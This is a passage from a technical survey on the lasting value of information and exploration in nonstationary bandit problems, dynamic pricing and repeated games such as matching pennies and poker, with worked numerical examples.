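Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, measure change differently, by how hard it is to predict the sequence of best actions, meaning the best option in round 1, the best option in round 2, and so on. They assume that the environment follows a random process whose probabilities the agent knows, but that the agent never sees this sequence.

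They use entropy, which is the average surprise of a random quantity, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p. Entropy is zero for a certainty and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin toss. The *entropy rate* H is the entropy of the whole sequence of best options divided by the number of rounds. When the sequence has the same statistics at all times, H is the uncertainty the agent would still have, in the long run, about the current best option if it knew which option had been best in every earlier round. A best option that alternates on a fixed schedule has an entropy rate of zero even though it changes every round.

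The main result is about Thompson sampling, a policy that goes back to Thompson's 1933 article. In each round the agent chooses each option with the probability, given everything it has seen, that the option is currently the best. Min and Russo prove that its average dynamic regret per round is at most

σ √(2 · |A| · H),

where |A| is the number of options and σ again measures noise.

The proof relates lost reward to information gained. Suppose that in some round the agent expects to lose L compared with the best option, and that its observation reduces the entropy of its beliefs about the best option by G on average. The ratio L²/G is the *information ratio*, and for Thompson sampling it never exceeds 2σ²|A|. Over T rounds, the agent can't gain more information about the sequence of best options than the sequence's total entropy, HT. For a given total of information, the total loss can be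 largest when the agent gains the same amount, H, in every round. Then L² is at most 2σ²|A|H, so L is at most √(2σ²|A|H), which is the bound.

Now suppose there are two options, and in each round there is a 1% chance that the best one changes. Then

H = 0.99 ln(1/0.99) + 0.01 ln(1/0.01) ≈ 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056.

This is about a twelfth of the entropy rate of fair coin tosses. The bound on the loss per round is σ√(4 × 0.056), or about 0.47σ. For payoffs that are either 0 or 1, σ is at most one half, so Thompson sampling loses at most about 0.24 per round.

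Min and Russo also give a simpler estimate using the *effective horizon* τ, which is 1 divided by the chance that the best option changes in a given round. Here τ is 100. The entropy rate is at most about (1 + ln τ)/τ, plus a term for uncertainty about which option becomes best next. With two options there is only one candidate, so that term is zero and the estimate is again 0.056. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the loss per round is proportional to σ√(|A|/τ). If nothing changes, the corresponding bound for T rounds is proportional to σ√(|A|/T). An agent whose best option changes every 100 rounds on average therefore faces roughly the same difficulty as one that repeatedly starts a new 100-round problem.

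### What the bounds prove

The entropy-rate bound and the guarantees for Rexp3 are upper bounds on what an agent loses by not knowing the best option. By themselves they don't imply that information must stay valuable, because the true loss could be far smaller, or an agent that never learned might do just as well.

Suppose that in the 1% example the better option wins 90% of the time and the other wins 10%, and that these rates swap whenever the best option changes. An agent that ignores all evidence is on the wrong option half the time, so it loses 0.4 per round. Thompson sampling loses at most 0.24, so learning is worth at least 0.16 per round, forever. An agent that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss is on the better option 89.2% of the time and loses about 0.086 per round, so learning is in fact worth at least 0.31 per round. Information therefore has perpetual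 value in the strong sense.

If the win rates are 60% and 40%, an agent can't lose more than 0.2 per round, so an upper bound of 0.24 is no use. Learning still helps, because an agent loses about 0.080 per round if it repeats its choice after wins and changes it after losses, compared with 0.1 if it ignores all evidence.

Min and Russo also prove a lower bound for a family of problems they construct. For any number of options k above one and any effective horizon τ of at least k, the family includes a problem in which every policy loses at least a constant times σ√(k/τ) per round. With k = 2 and τ = 100, the better option is redrawn at random every 50 rounds, so half the time it stays the same. The better option gives an average reward of 0.1 and the other gives 0, with noise whose standard deviation is 1, ten times the difference. Every policy loses at least 0.025 per round, while choosing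 blindly loses 0.05.

In this problem, being told the best option would be worth at least 0.025 per round forever. But this result, like the lower bounds of Besbes and Huang and their colleagues, applies to problems built to be hard. Other problems with the same amount of change can be much easier, and in some the agent has nothing to track.

### Change that leaves the best option alone

Min and Russo illustrate this with a simulation inspired by A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a web page to see which works better. Each version's average payoff is the sum of two fluctuating parts. One part is common to both versions, such as a holiday's effect on sales, and the other is specific to each version. In one run, the common part varied on a time scale of 10 rounds and the specific parts on a time scale of 50. Both payoffs were extremely volatile, but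 the better version changed only five times in 1,000 rounds.

The simulation then varied the two time scales separately and tested Thompson sampling along with three variants that use only the last 10, 50 or 100 observations. Regret depended on how fast the specific parts changed and hardly at all on how fast the common part did. This agrees with the theory, since a change that raises or lowers all options equally doesn't affect which is best. The effective horizon for this kind of fluctuation is about π times the specific time scale, or about 157 rounds.

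A variation budget, by contrast, counts common drift in full. Two options that rise and fall together can use up a budget proportional to T without giving the agent a reason to switch. Entropy has a different weakness. H is large when the best option keeps switching unpredictably between two that are almost equally good, even though the agent loses almost nothing by ignoring the switches. Min and Russo avoid both problems with a target that switches options only when the current one has become worse than the best by more than some tolerance D. If v is the average drift per round in how far options fall short of the best, the target switches at a rate of about v/D. Ignoring logarithms, the agent's loss per round is at most about D + σ√(|A|v/D), and the best choice of D makes this proportional to the cube root of v. Besbes and colleagues found the same cube root, but here v excludes drift common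 to all options.

News recommendation shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Min and Russo describe a Yahoo dataset of 271 articles, with 19 to 25 available at any time and each available for 17.9 hours on average. In a simplified model with 25 slots, where an article lasts τ visits on average, some article changes about every τ/25 visits. The best article changes only about every 0.54τ visits, or 13 to 14 times less often, because most new articles aren't the best one available.

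The site still has to keep trying new articles because it can't know in advance which will be best. Tyler's argument about boredom depends on a world like this, where new and valuable unknowns keep arriving. An agent whose only goal is clicks would have reason to keep sampling unfamiliar articles for as long as editors kept publishing them.

### Learning without exploring

Information can stay valuable forever even if the agent never needs to explore. Min and Russo give the example of a small investor who divides their wealth among several stocks each day. Prices are public and the investor is too small to move them, so the investor sees how every stock did, including those they didn't hold. If the market keeps changing unpredictably, the investor may need new information every day, but never has to buy a worse stock to get it. For problems like this, the bound on the loss per round becomes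 σ√(2H), which no longer includes the number of options. The bound applies even to a greedy policy, which always chooses what looks best on present evidence and, in these problems, does at least as well as Thompson sampling.

In the example of two options that swap win rates, a win on one is exactly as informative as a loss on the other, so the agent learns equally fast whichever it chooses. Information is worth at least 0.31 per round forever, but the agent never gives up any expected reward to acquire it. Perpetual value in the strong sense therefore doesn't guarantee perpetual exploration. Exploration continues only if there is also something worth knowing that the agent can't learn while choosing the option that already looks best.

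*Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) applies this idea to a controller that adjusts an input to keep a system's output as steady as possible. Once the controller has a correct model of the system, it cancels everything predictable in the output and leaves only random disturbances of known strength. If the system changes so that the old control rule no longer works, the output fluctuates more than those disturbances alone would cause. The controller can therefore detect such changes during normal operation. It experiments only at the start and after an alarm.

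Madhusudanarao and Singh prove that, with high probability, the controller's total loss over T rounds with C changes is at most of order (C + 1) ln T. A bandit agent's worst-case loss is at least of order √T, even with only two changes. The controller's guarantee requires changes to be large enough to detect and far enough apart. The controller may never detect some changes that leave the best control rule the same, but these don't worsen its performance.

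### Exploring less and still noticing

A bandit agent may get no such warning, because an option it has abandoned can become the best one while the reward from the option it is using stays the same. Huang and colleagues explain why algorithms designed for an unchanging world then fail. Such an algorithm tries a poor option only about ln T times in T rounds. A good change detector also needs about ln T observations after a change, so collecting them at that rate would take time proportional to T, and the agent would spend most of its remaining rounds on the wrong option before it noticed the change.

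Huang and colleagues therefore add forced checks, in which the agent tries every option in turn regardless of how good it looks. When a detector signals that any option's payoff has changed, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again. Checking more often detects changes sooner but loses more reward. With N changes, the best share of rounds to spend on checks is proportional to √(A N ln T / T), but the agent usually doesn't know N. It therefore starts with few checks and increases the rate after each alarm. If the changes are far enough apart, the regret is at most of order √(A N T ln T), which exceeds the lower bound only by a logarithmic factor.

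In *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024), the agent instead checks often after an alarm, then less often as time passes without another. The gap between checks grows in proportion to the square root of the time since the last alarm, so an agent that has gone a million rounds without an alarm checks a tenth as often as one that has gone 10,000. This method achieves nearly the same upper bound without knowing the number of changes. An extended version ignores alarms when the best option seems unchanged, and its bound depends only on how often the best option changes.

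Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 20,000 rounds and four changes. Combined with a simple detector, it had the lowest regret of the methods they compared. They also tried 99 changes in the same number of rounds, too many for their theorem to apply. Algorithms given the number of changes in advance explored heavily and still missed some of them, so they gave up reward for information they couldn't use. The diminishing schedule did better because it explored less.

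A restless option's payoff can fluctuate even when its long-run average hasn't changed, and a detector may mistake these fluctuations for a real change. Li and colleagues (2026) extend the diminishing schedule to this case. They compare the agent with one that uses the same basic algorithm but is told when each change happens. The upper bound on the agent's extra regret grows with the square root of the time ordinary fluctuations take to average out.

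Under the diminishing schedule, the number of forced checks in the n rounds after an alarm is proportional to √n. If real changes keep triggering an alarm every n rounds, the agent spends a steady share of its time on checks, proportional to 1/√n. If the changes stop, the checks continue, but their share of the agent's time falls towards zero, as exploration does in an unchanging world.

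## When change makes information worthless

Regret is what an agent loses through ignorance. The value of information is how much of that loss the agent could avoid by learning something in time to use it. When the world changes too fast, regret can stay high while the value of information falls almost to zero, as with the option that reset every round.

Suppose that two options have average payoffs that fluctuate independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each average follows a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which it keeps a fraction γ of its previous value each period and receives a random push just large enough to keep its overall spread the same. When γ is near 1 the averages drift slowly, and when it is near 0 they are almost new draws every period. An agent that chooses blindly earns 0 per period in the long run. An agent that knew both current averages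 before choosing would earn 1/√π, or about 0.564, per period, which is the expected value of the larger of two such draws. The difference between the two agents' earnings is the same for every value of γ.

If the agent knows only the averages from one period ago, its best guess for each current average is γ times the old value, so it earns 0.564γ. When γ is 0.9, information from the last period recovers 90% of the loss from ignorance. When γ is 0.1, it recovers 10%, and information from two periods ago recovers only 1%.

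### How long information lasts

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, use *information durability* to mean how much a reward observed now changes beliefs about later rewards. They argue that most bandit algorithms don't account for durability, and so give up immediate reward for information that goes out of date before they can use it.

Their main example resembles the earlier game with an option that resets at random, but with more extreme numbers. It has two coins, and heads pays $1. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and each round it has a 99% chance of being replaced by a new coin chosen the same way. The best plan is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents a round. By the recheck formula, a patient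 agent should try the second coin only if its chance of replacement is below about 1%.

Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is best. The second coin beats the first about half the time, so Thompson sampling tosses it in at least 49.5% of rounds and earns at most 75 cents a round. A player who knew every coin in advance would earn 99.5 cents. Not knowing the coins therefore costs only half a cent a round, but Thompson sampling gives up about 24 cents a round trying to learn about them. The entropy-rate bound on its losses still holds, but it is about 83 cents a round, which is too high to rule out much.

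Adding many more coins like the second, of which only 1% always land heads, worsens the problem. With enough of them, at least one almost certainly beats the first coin at any given moment, so Thompson sampling almost never tosses the first. But it can't identify the better coin, and it earns at most 2 cents a round. Standard adjustments for changing environments, such as discarding old observations, don't solve the problem because they improve the agent's estimates of current payoffs but not its decisions about which information is worth gathering.

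Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling. In each round, the agent draws an imaginary sequence of all future rewards from its beliefs. It then estimates each option's current reward as if that sequence were the true future, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. If an option changes slowly, its future rewards are strong evidence about its present state, so the estimate varies widely from draw to draw and the agent sometimes tries the option even when it looks worse. The evidence is weaker for an option that changes quickly, so the estimate stays close to the agent's best guess. In the two-coin game, the estimate for the second coin stays near 0.5, so the agent never tosses it. In an unchanging world, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling behave identically.

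Liu and colleagues measure regret against someone who has seen every past reward from every option, not someone who always knows the best option. Their proofs use a comparison with someone who has seen every future reward, which is at least as demanding a standard in the models they study. In games like the one with two coins, their bound on predictive sampling's regret falls to zero as the chance of replacement approaches 100%. At some intermediate rates of change, every policy's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

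### Why exploring less can earn more

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods in the AR(1) world described above, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each observed reward. When an agent has not tried an option for a long time, both methods draw a value for it from a bell curve centred on 0. Thompson sampling uses a curve with a variance of 1, however fast the option changes. For predictive sampling, the formula in both papers reduces in this case to a variance of 1 − √(1 − γ²).

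| Fraction kept each period (γ) | Value of knowing last period's averages | Spread of Thompson sampling's draw | Spread of predictive sampling's draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.282 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.508 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.559 | 1 | 0.93 |

The difference matters most when one option changes quickly and the other slowly. Suppose γ is 0.1 for the first option and 0.9 for the second, and the agent estimates that the second currently yields a reward of 0.8. Thompson sampling still switches to the first option more than a fifth of the time. Each switch lowers the expected reward by 0.8, and 90% of what the agent learns is out of date by the next period. Predictive sampling almost never switches unless the agent is very unsure about the second option.

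Liu and colleagues tested 15 pairs of options, with γ between 0.1 and 0.5 for one option and between 0.1 and 0.9 for the other. Over 1,000 periods, predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling for every pair. For the pair with γ values of 0.1 and 0.9, it was also ahead throughout the first 200 periods, so it did not give up early earnings to earn more later. Both methods earned more when the options changed more slowly.

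They also compared predictive sampling with Rexp3, two other methods that discount or discard old observations, and a version of Thompson sampling that assumes nothing ever changes. With two similar options, each with γ = 0.85, predictive sampling explored much less than the others and collected the most reward. In another test, a fast-changing option had an average reward of 0.65 with γ = 0.1, and a slow-changing one had an average of 0.55 with γ = 0.99. The slow option's reward still exceeded 0.65 about a quarter of the time, often for long stretches. The version of Thompson sampling that assumes no change gradually stopped choosing the slow option. In a sample run, the methods that discount or discard old data kept choosing it often, regardless of its current reward, while predictive sampling chose it less often overall but more often when its reward was high.

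In these experiments, predictive sampling was given the exact process by which the options change, which a real agent would have to estimate. It also does not fully account for how long information stays useful. Liu and colleagues give the example of an option whose average reward changes at fixed intervals and whose rewards contain no noise. A single future reward from the same interval reveals the current average, so predictive sampling explores about as much when the interval is short as when it is long. The method can also explore too much. If the safe coin's average reward is 0.8, a patient agent should ignore the second coin once the chance of replacement exceeds 25%, but predictive sampling keeps trying it until that chance reaches 40%.

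### A monopolist that loses track of demand

The seller in Rothschild's problem could stop learning because demand never changed and charging the informative prices sacrificed too much profit. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, studied a monopolist that maximises discounted profit over an infinite future while its demand curve changes at random times. The firm can't observe these changes directly. They found that, depending on the discount rate and how often demand switches, the firm either experiments to an extreme degree and tracks the current demand curve well, or experiments moderately and tracks it poorly.

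At the boundary between the two regimes, a tiny change in the firm's impatience or in the rate of switching makes the best policy jump. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the firm's current price maximises immediate profit and gives the same expected sales under both demand curves. Moving the price by a small amount x loses profit proportional to x², because profit is flat at its peak. The difference in expected sales between the two curves is proportional to x, and the speed of learning is proportional to the square of that difference, so it is also proportional to x². Doubling the price change therefore quadruples both the lost profit and the information gained. The firm should move its price as far as it can if the information is worth more than the lost profit, and not at all if it is worth less.

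Keller and Rady show that in the regime of moderate experimentation, the firm eventually becomes trapped in part of its range of actions and never uses the rest again. The two demand curves from Harrison and colleagues, with best prices of about 0.78 and 1.33, can illustrate how. Suppose demand now switches between them at random, spending half its time on each, and the seller maximises only the expected profit on the next sale.

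When this seller gives the first curve a one-third chance, it charges 1, where the curves cross and sales reveal nothing. But it knows that demand may have switched, so it raises that chance towards one half and lowers its price below 1. Poor sales may later push the chance back towards one third, but sales become less and less informative as the price approaches 1, so the chance never falls below one third again. Unlike Rothschild's seller, this one keeps learning and adjusting its price. But from then on it only charges between 0.78 and 1, even though demand follows the second curve half the time, when the best price is 1.33.

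*Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly* (Keller and Rady, 1999) presents a related model of two firms whose customers sometimes see their products as close substitutes and sometimes as very different. The firms learn more about their customers when their prices are further apart, because a price gap shifts more sales if the products are close substitutes. When information has little value, both firms charge the price that maximises immediate profit, but when it is worth more, they create a price gap to learn.

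These experiments are temporary, and they are most likely when the market changes at a moderate rate. If it rarely changes, the firms usually know which state they are in, and if it changes very often, they have too little time to use what they learn. In the recheck model, an agent also waits the shortest time before checking when the rate of change is moderate.

### When drift teaches nothing

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, tested whether a changing world makes an agent that has stopped learning start again. Their agent repeatedly estimates an unknown quantity and then acts as if the estimate were correct. In their basic example, the response to an action x is θx plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the agent chooses x by subtracting 1 from its estimate of θ. If the estimate reaches 1, the agent sets x to 0. The response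 is then pure noise, which contains no information about θ, so the estimate never changes again.

With θ fixed at 2.5, about 20% of 2,000 simulated runs settled at 1. Keskin and Zeevi then let θ rise slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fall back repeatedly. The share of runs that got stuck was still about 20%, since an agent that multiplies θ by zero can't detect even large changes in it. When θ followed a random walk, which sometimes brought it close to 1, the share rose to 45%.

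Drift helped only when it carried θ steadily away from 1. In one simulation, θ rose from about 3.4 to 9.6 over 10,000 periods, and the estimate tracked it in more than 96% of runs. A larger θ produces a stronger response relative to the noise, so the estimate is less likely to reach 1. Deliberate variation in the agent's own actions is more reliable because it produces information however the environment changes.

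In this example the information remains valuable. An agent stuck at x = 0 would benefit from learning that θ is 4, and one experiment with a large x would provide strong evidence of it. The agent stays ignorant because its rule ignores what an action will reveal. Keskin and Zeevi show that such an agent can avoid the trap without deliberate experiments if it bases its estimates only on suitably chosen stretches of recent data. An estimate from a few weak responses is very noisy, so it soon jumps away from 1.

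### Sudden and gradual change

Information also lasts longer when change comes in large, rare steps. Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, compare gradual and sudden changes for a seller who must learn a demand curve from its own sales. They cap the sum of the squared changes in the curve's parameters. If the changes can be arbitrarily small, every pricing policy has a worst-case regret of order at least T^(2/3) over T periods, the same dependence on T that Besbes and colleagues found for a fixed budget. If every change must exceed some minimum size, a suitable policy keeps regret to order √T ln T.

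A sudden change can make everything the seller has learned worthless overnight, but a large change is easy to detect, and what the seller learns afterwards stays true until the next one. Gradual change can proceed in steps too small to be worth detecting. In the proof, each step costs the seller about T^(1/3), either because it fails to notice the step or because it pays to learn the new curve, and there is room for about T^(1/3) such steps. The cap also limits the number of large changes, however long the seller stays in business, so this result doesn't cover a market in which sudden changes continue at a steady rate. The advantage of sudden change is also slow to appear. If the constants in the two bounds were equal, the bound for sudden change would become the smaller one only after about 24 million periods.

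A seller facing gradual change does best to keep testing prices and either ignore data older than a certain age or give data less weight as it ages. One facing sudden change does best to keep all its data until a test detects a change, as in the method of Huang and colleagues. Keskin and Zeevi conclude that a seller in a changing market should collect more data than one in a fixed market, even though less of it will be relevant at any given time.

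If the cap on total change grows in proportion to T, demand can change substantially every period, and every policy's worst-case regret also grows in proportion to T. As before, regret of this size doesn't show whether learning is still worthwhile.

### Aiming at a steadier target

An agent that can't keep up with the best option can aim instead for a sequence of choices that is worse but easier to predict. Min and Russo call such a target *satisficing*, a term for settling on what is good enough. They prove that if the target's entropy rate is low, an agent can get nearly as much reward as the target would yield, however erratic the environment is.

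In the two-coin game, always tossing the first coin is such a target. It never changes, so its entropy rate is zero and an agent that adopts it has nothing to learn. The agent earns only half a cent less per round than it would with perfect tracking.

In other cases, an agent can still learn plenty by pursuing a steadier target. Suppose there are two options, and each one's average payoff has a slow part and a fast part, both with a standard deviation of 1. The fast part is a new random draw every period. An agent that always had the better option would earn about 0.80 per period, but past observations don't help predict the fast parts. An agent that aims only to choose the option with the better slow part can earn up to 0.56. It should keep gathering information about the slow parts for as long as they keep changing, and give up on the remaining 0.24.

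### When change keeps information valuable

Unpredictable change gives information lasting value only if the information stays true long enough for the agent to use it and could lead the agent to choose differently. The agent must also be able to spare whatever it gives up to make the observation, including any lost reward. If this loss comes before the benefit, the agent must be patient enough to wait.

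If any one of these conditions fails, exploration can end. In the recheck model with a safe payoff of 0.8, a good payoff of 1 and a 5% chance of a switch each period, a patient agent rechecks forever and gains an average of 0.034 per period from it. The agent would stop if the chance of a switch rose to 12.5%, because its information would no longer last long enough. It would also stop if the good payoff fell to 0.8, because nothing it found could then justify leaving the safe option. A fee of 1.2 per check would also stop it. With no fee and the original payoffs, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.83 would be too impatient to check.

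An agent may not know whether these conditions hold. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of the coin game in which the safe coin lands heads 80% of the time. In one, the chance of replacement is 0.001 per round, and the agent should keep coming back to the second coin. In another, the chance is 0.999, and the agent should never toss the second coin. Their first piece of advice for a typical changing environment is to never stop exploring, which would be a mistake in that version.

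In the third version the agent doesn't know the chance of replacement, so it also has to learn how quickly its information goes out of date. This gives it an extra reason to explore at first. But if that chance is fixed, the agent needs to learn it only once, and if the chance is high, the agent can permanently ignore the second coin after learning this.

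## What an agent needs to know about an opponent

Unlike a drifting payoff, an opponent may change its behaviour because the agent has learned to predict it. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The agent wins 1 from the opponent if their choices match and loses 1 to the opponent if they differ. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

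Suppose the opponent plays heads at random 60% of the time. An agent that knows this plays heads every round and earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average. An agent that knows the opponent favours one side but has no idea which earns 0 on average whatever it plays. Knowing which side is therefore worth 0.2 per round. If the opponent plays heads and tails equally often at random, both choices earn 0 on average, so knowing its strategy is worth nothing.

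The agent can learn about this opponent without giving up any reward, because it sees both coins whichever side it plays. After about 100 rounds, a 60% share of heads is two standard errors away from an even split. From then on, the agent can keep gaining 0.2 per round without any new information, because the opponent's habit is fixed, like any other unchanging part of the environment.

### Playing safe

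A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If the agent plays heads at random half the time, it earns 0 on average against any opponent, even one that knows its strategy. This is the agent's *minimax strategy*, the one with the best worst-case average payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a *value*, an average payoff that one player can guarantee getting and the other can prevent that player from exceeding. The value of matching pennies is 0. When both players in such a game use minimax strategies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

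To play minimax, an agent needs to know the rules and the payoffs, but nothing about its opponent. Minimax is safe, but the agent gives up the 0.2 per round it could have earned from the biased player.

To earn any of that 0.2, the agent has to become more predictable. If it plays heads with probability h and the opponent plays heads with probability q, the agent's average payoff is (2h − 1)(2q − 1). Against the 60% player, raising h from 0.5 to 0.75 earns 0.1 per round, and raising it to 1 earns 0.2. But an opponent that notices and switches to playing only tails would win 0.5 per round if h is 0.75 and 1 if h is 1. Either way, the agent risks five times what it hopes to gain, so favoring heads is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent has made this switch is below one sixth.

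### Winning at poker without studying the opponent

The minimax strategy in matching pennies wins nothing on average, however badly the opponent plays. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) explains why poker is different by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses money even against an equilibrium player. A frequency mistake is choosing sound actions with the wrong probabilities, which loses nothing unless the opponent exploits it. Players of matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors can make only frequency mistakes. Poker players also make many expected-value mistakes, so an equilibrium strategy can win a lot of money from them without any information about how they play.

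Between about 2015 and 2020, researchers used this approach to build the first superhuman poker programs. They essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. The program Libratus beat top professionals at the no-limit version after more than 15 million core-hours of computation. No-limit hold'em remains unsolved, as *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes, but programs can approximate its equilibrium closely enough to beat people.

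GTO Wizard AI, a current program of this type, does not model or adjust to individual opponents. It beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals typically win about 5 per 100. Provost and colleagues also had it play 5,000 hands against each of a range of language models available by early 2026. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, and the much older GPT-4 lost 136, more than the roughly 65 it would have lost by folding every hand.

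Better knowledge of the game alone can close much of this gap. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 written advice from expert players, selected to fit each situation. The model's losses to the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, although the advice contained nothing about this opponent.

Provost and colleagues think the language models are probably highly exploitable, because they mix their actions too little, which reveals what cards they hold. GTO Wizard AI wins from their expected-value mistakes but doesn't exploit what their actions reveal. A program that studied how they play might win considerably more.

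### Exploiting a weakness with a limit on losses

Learning about a poker opponent can be expensive. A player who folds normally doesn't see the other player's cards, and sometimes the only way to see them is to call a bet that will probably lose. In a poker contest designed to test how well language models adapt, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, removed this difficulty by revealing both players' cards after every hand and giving each model the full history of its current 100-hand match. They told the models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

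*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) measured how much such departures can gain and how much they put at risk. The experiments used Leduc hold'em, a six-card form of poker small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best reply to any strategy. All 24 test opponents departed from equilibrium. Half made one or two glaring errors, and half made small errors throughout the game. An agent that knew each opponent's strategy perfectly would have gained an average of 1.17 chips per hand over the equilibrium baseline, which is the most that information about these opponents could be worth.

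Li and Huang's program starts with the equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation. When a frequency clearly differs from the equilibrium frequency, the program builds a cautious model of the opponent. It then computes a strategy against an imaginary player who follows the model part of the time and otherwise plays as well as possible. The program uses this strategy only if its *exploitability*, the most that a perfect adversary could win from it beyond the value of the game, is at most 0.15 chips per hand.

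With this limit, the program gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand in the last fifth of an 800-hand match, and it gained reliably from 13 of the 24 opponents. A simpler program that used the same model but played a full best response to it half the time gained slightly more, 0.227 chips per hand, but a perfect adversary could have taken 2.04 chips per hand from it.

When an agent departs from equilibrium in matching pennies, its gain and its risk rise in proportion, but in Leduc hold'em small departures gain much more relative to their risk. Against one opponent that called too often, a half-strength departure based on a perfect model of that opponent captured 46% of the possible gain, with only 6% of the exploitability of a full best response.

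Li and Huang also tested opponents that set traps. One played badly on purpose, waited for the program to start exploiting it, and then switched to the best possible reply. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with its limit and 1.25 without it. Another opponent calculated the best reply every time the program changed strategy. It won 1.79 chips per hand when the program had no limit, and less than a hundredth of that when it did.

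The limit protects the program from losses, but the program still needs a lot of evidence before it can gain anything. To confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, it needs roughly 1,000 observations of the relevant situation, and an 800-hand match provides only tens of them. Of the 12 opponents with small, scattered errors, the program found enough evidence to exploit one in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000.

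These opponents kept the same strategy throughout. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) deals with opponents that shift between styles, and warns that an agent may keep trusting a history that no longer applies. It also warns that departures which each look reasonable can add up to a large risk over many hands. If an opponent changed style every few hundred hands, Li and Huang's program might never get enough evidence to act on. The program would then keep playing the equilibrium strategy and be unable to exploit the opponent's real weaknesses, much as rechecking an option is not worthwhile when its state changes too fast.

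### When an opponent sets unknown payoffs

A poker player knows the rules, but an agent in an *adversarial bandit* problem doesn't know the payoffs, which an opponent may set differently for every option in every round. The agent sees only the payoff of the option it chose. It has to randomise its choices, because it does terribly if the opponent can predict them. With two options, the opponent can give a payoff of 0 to the option the agent is about to choose and 1 to the other. After T rounds the agent has nothing, although at least one of the options has a total payoff of T/2 or more.

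Exp3, the algorithm that Rexp3 restarts at intervals, is the standard solution. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed it in the 1990s. With K options and payoffs between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an option completely at random with a small probability γ. Otherwise pick each option with a probability proportional to its weight.
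3. Divide the payoff by the overall probability of having picked that option, and credit the option with the result. Credit the other options with nothing.
4. Multiply the chosen option's weight by e^(γ × credit / K), and repeat from step 2.

The division in step 3 corrects for how rarely the agent tries some options. If the agent picks an option one time in ten and it yields a reward of 0.7, the option gets a credit of 7 in that round and nothing in the other nine. Its average credit is then 0.7 per round, the same as if the agent had seen its reward every time. Without this correction, an option could fall behind just because the agent rarely tried it.

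Exp3's static regret, its expected shortfall against the best single option in hindsight, is at most

(e − 1)γT + K ln K / γ.

The first term is the loss from exploring at random and reacting to noisy credits, and it grows every round. The second is the loss from learning slowly, which a larger γ reduces. For a given γ, a longer game increases the first term but not the second, so the best γ is smaller when the game is longer. It equals √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)), which makes the bound about 2.62√(TK ln K).

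With two options and a million rounds, γ is about 0.0009, so the agent makes a forced random pick about once every 1,100 rounds. Its static regret is at most about 3,090, or 0.003 per round. With 100 million rounds, it makes a forced pick about once every 11,000 rounds. The total number of forced picks rises from about 900 to about 9,000, and it grows without limit as the game gets longer. An agent that doesn't know how long the game will last can restart Exp3 for longer and longer stretches, and its forced exploration then never ends. But the share of rounds it spends on forced exploration and its static regret per round both fall towards zero, so this supports perpetual value only in the weak sense.

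The same guarantee makes Exp3 good at matching pennies. Payoffs there range from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound to about 0.006 per round over a million rounds. Whatever the opponent does, either always playing heads or always playing tails would have earned at least 0, so the agent's expected loss is at most about 0.006 per round. Against the 60% player, always playing heads would have earned 0.2 per round, so Exp3 earns at least about 0.194 on average. It does this without knowing the rules or seeing the opponent's coin. In a long enough game, an agent can therefore exploit a fixed weakness while risking very little per round. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the bound is about 0.195 per round, which leaves a guaranteed gain of only about 0.005.

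Static regret doesn't measure whether an agent could have earned more by tracking the opponent. Suppose the opponent plays heads for the first half-million rounds and tails for the rest. Playing either side throughout would have earned an average of 0, so Exp3's guarantee is only roughly 0 per round, while an agent that noticed the switch could earn almost 1. Dynamic regret would include this missed reward.

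### A secret that gives itself away

An agent may also know something about the world that its opponent doesn't, and using that knowledge can reveal it. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated zero-sum games in which one player knows a fixed fact that the other does not. Renault's *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* extended their model to facts that change.

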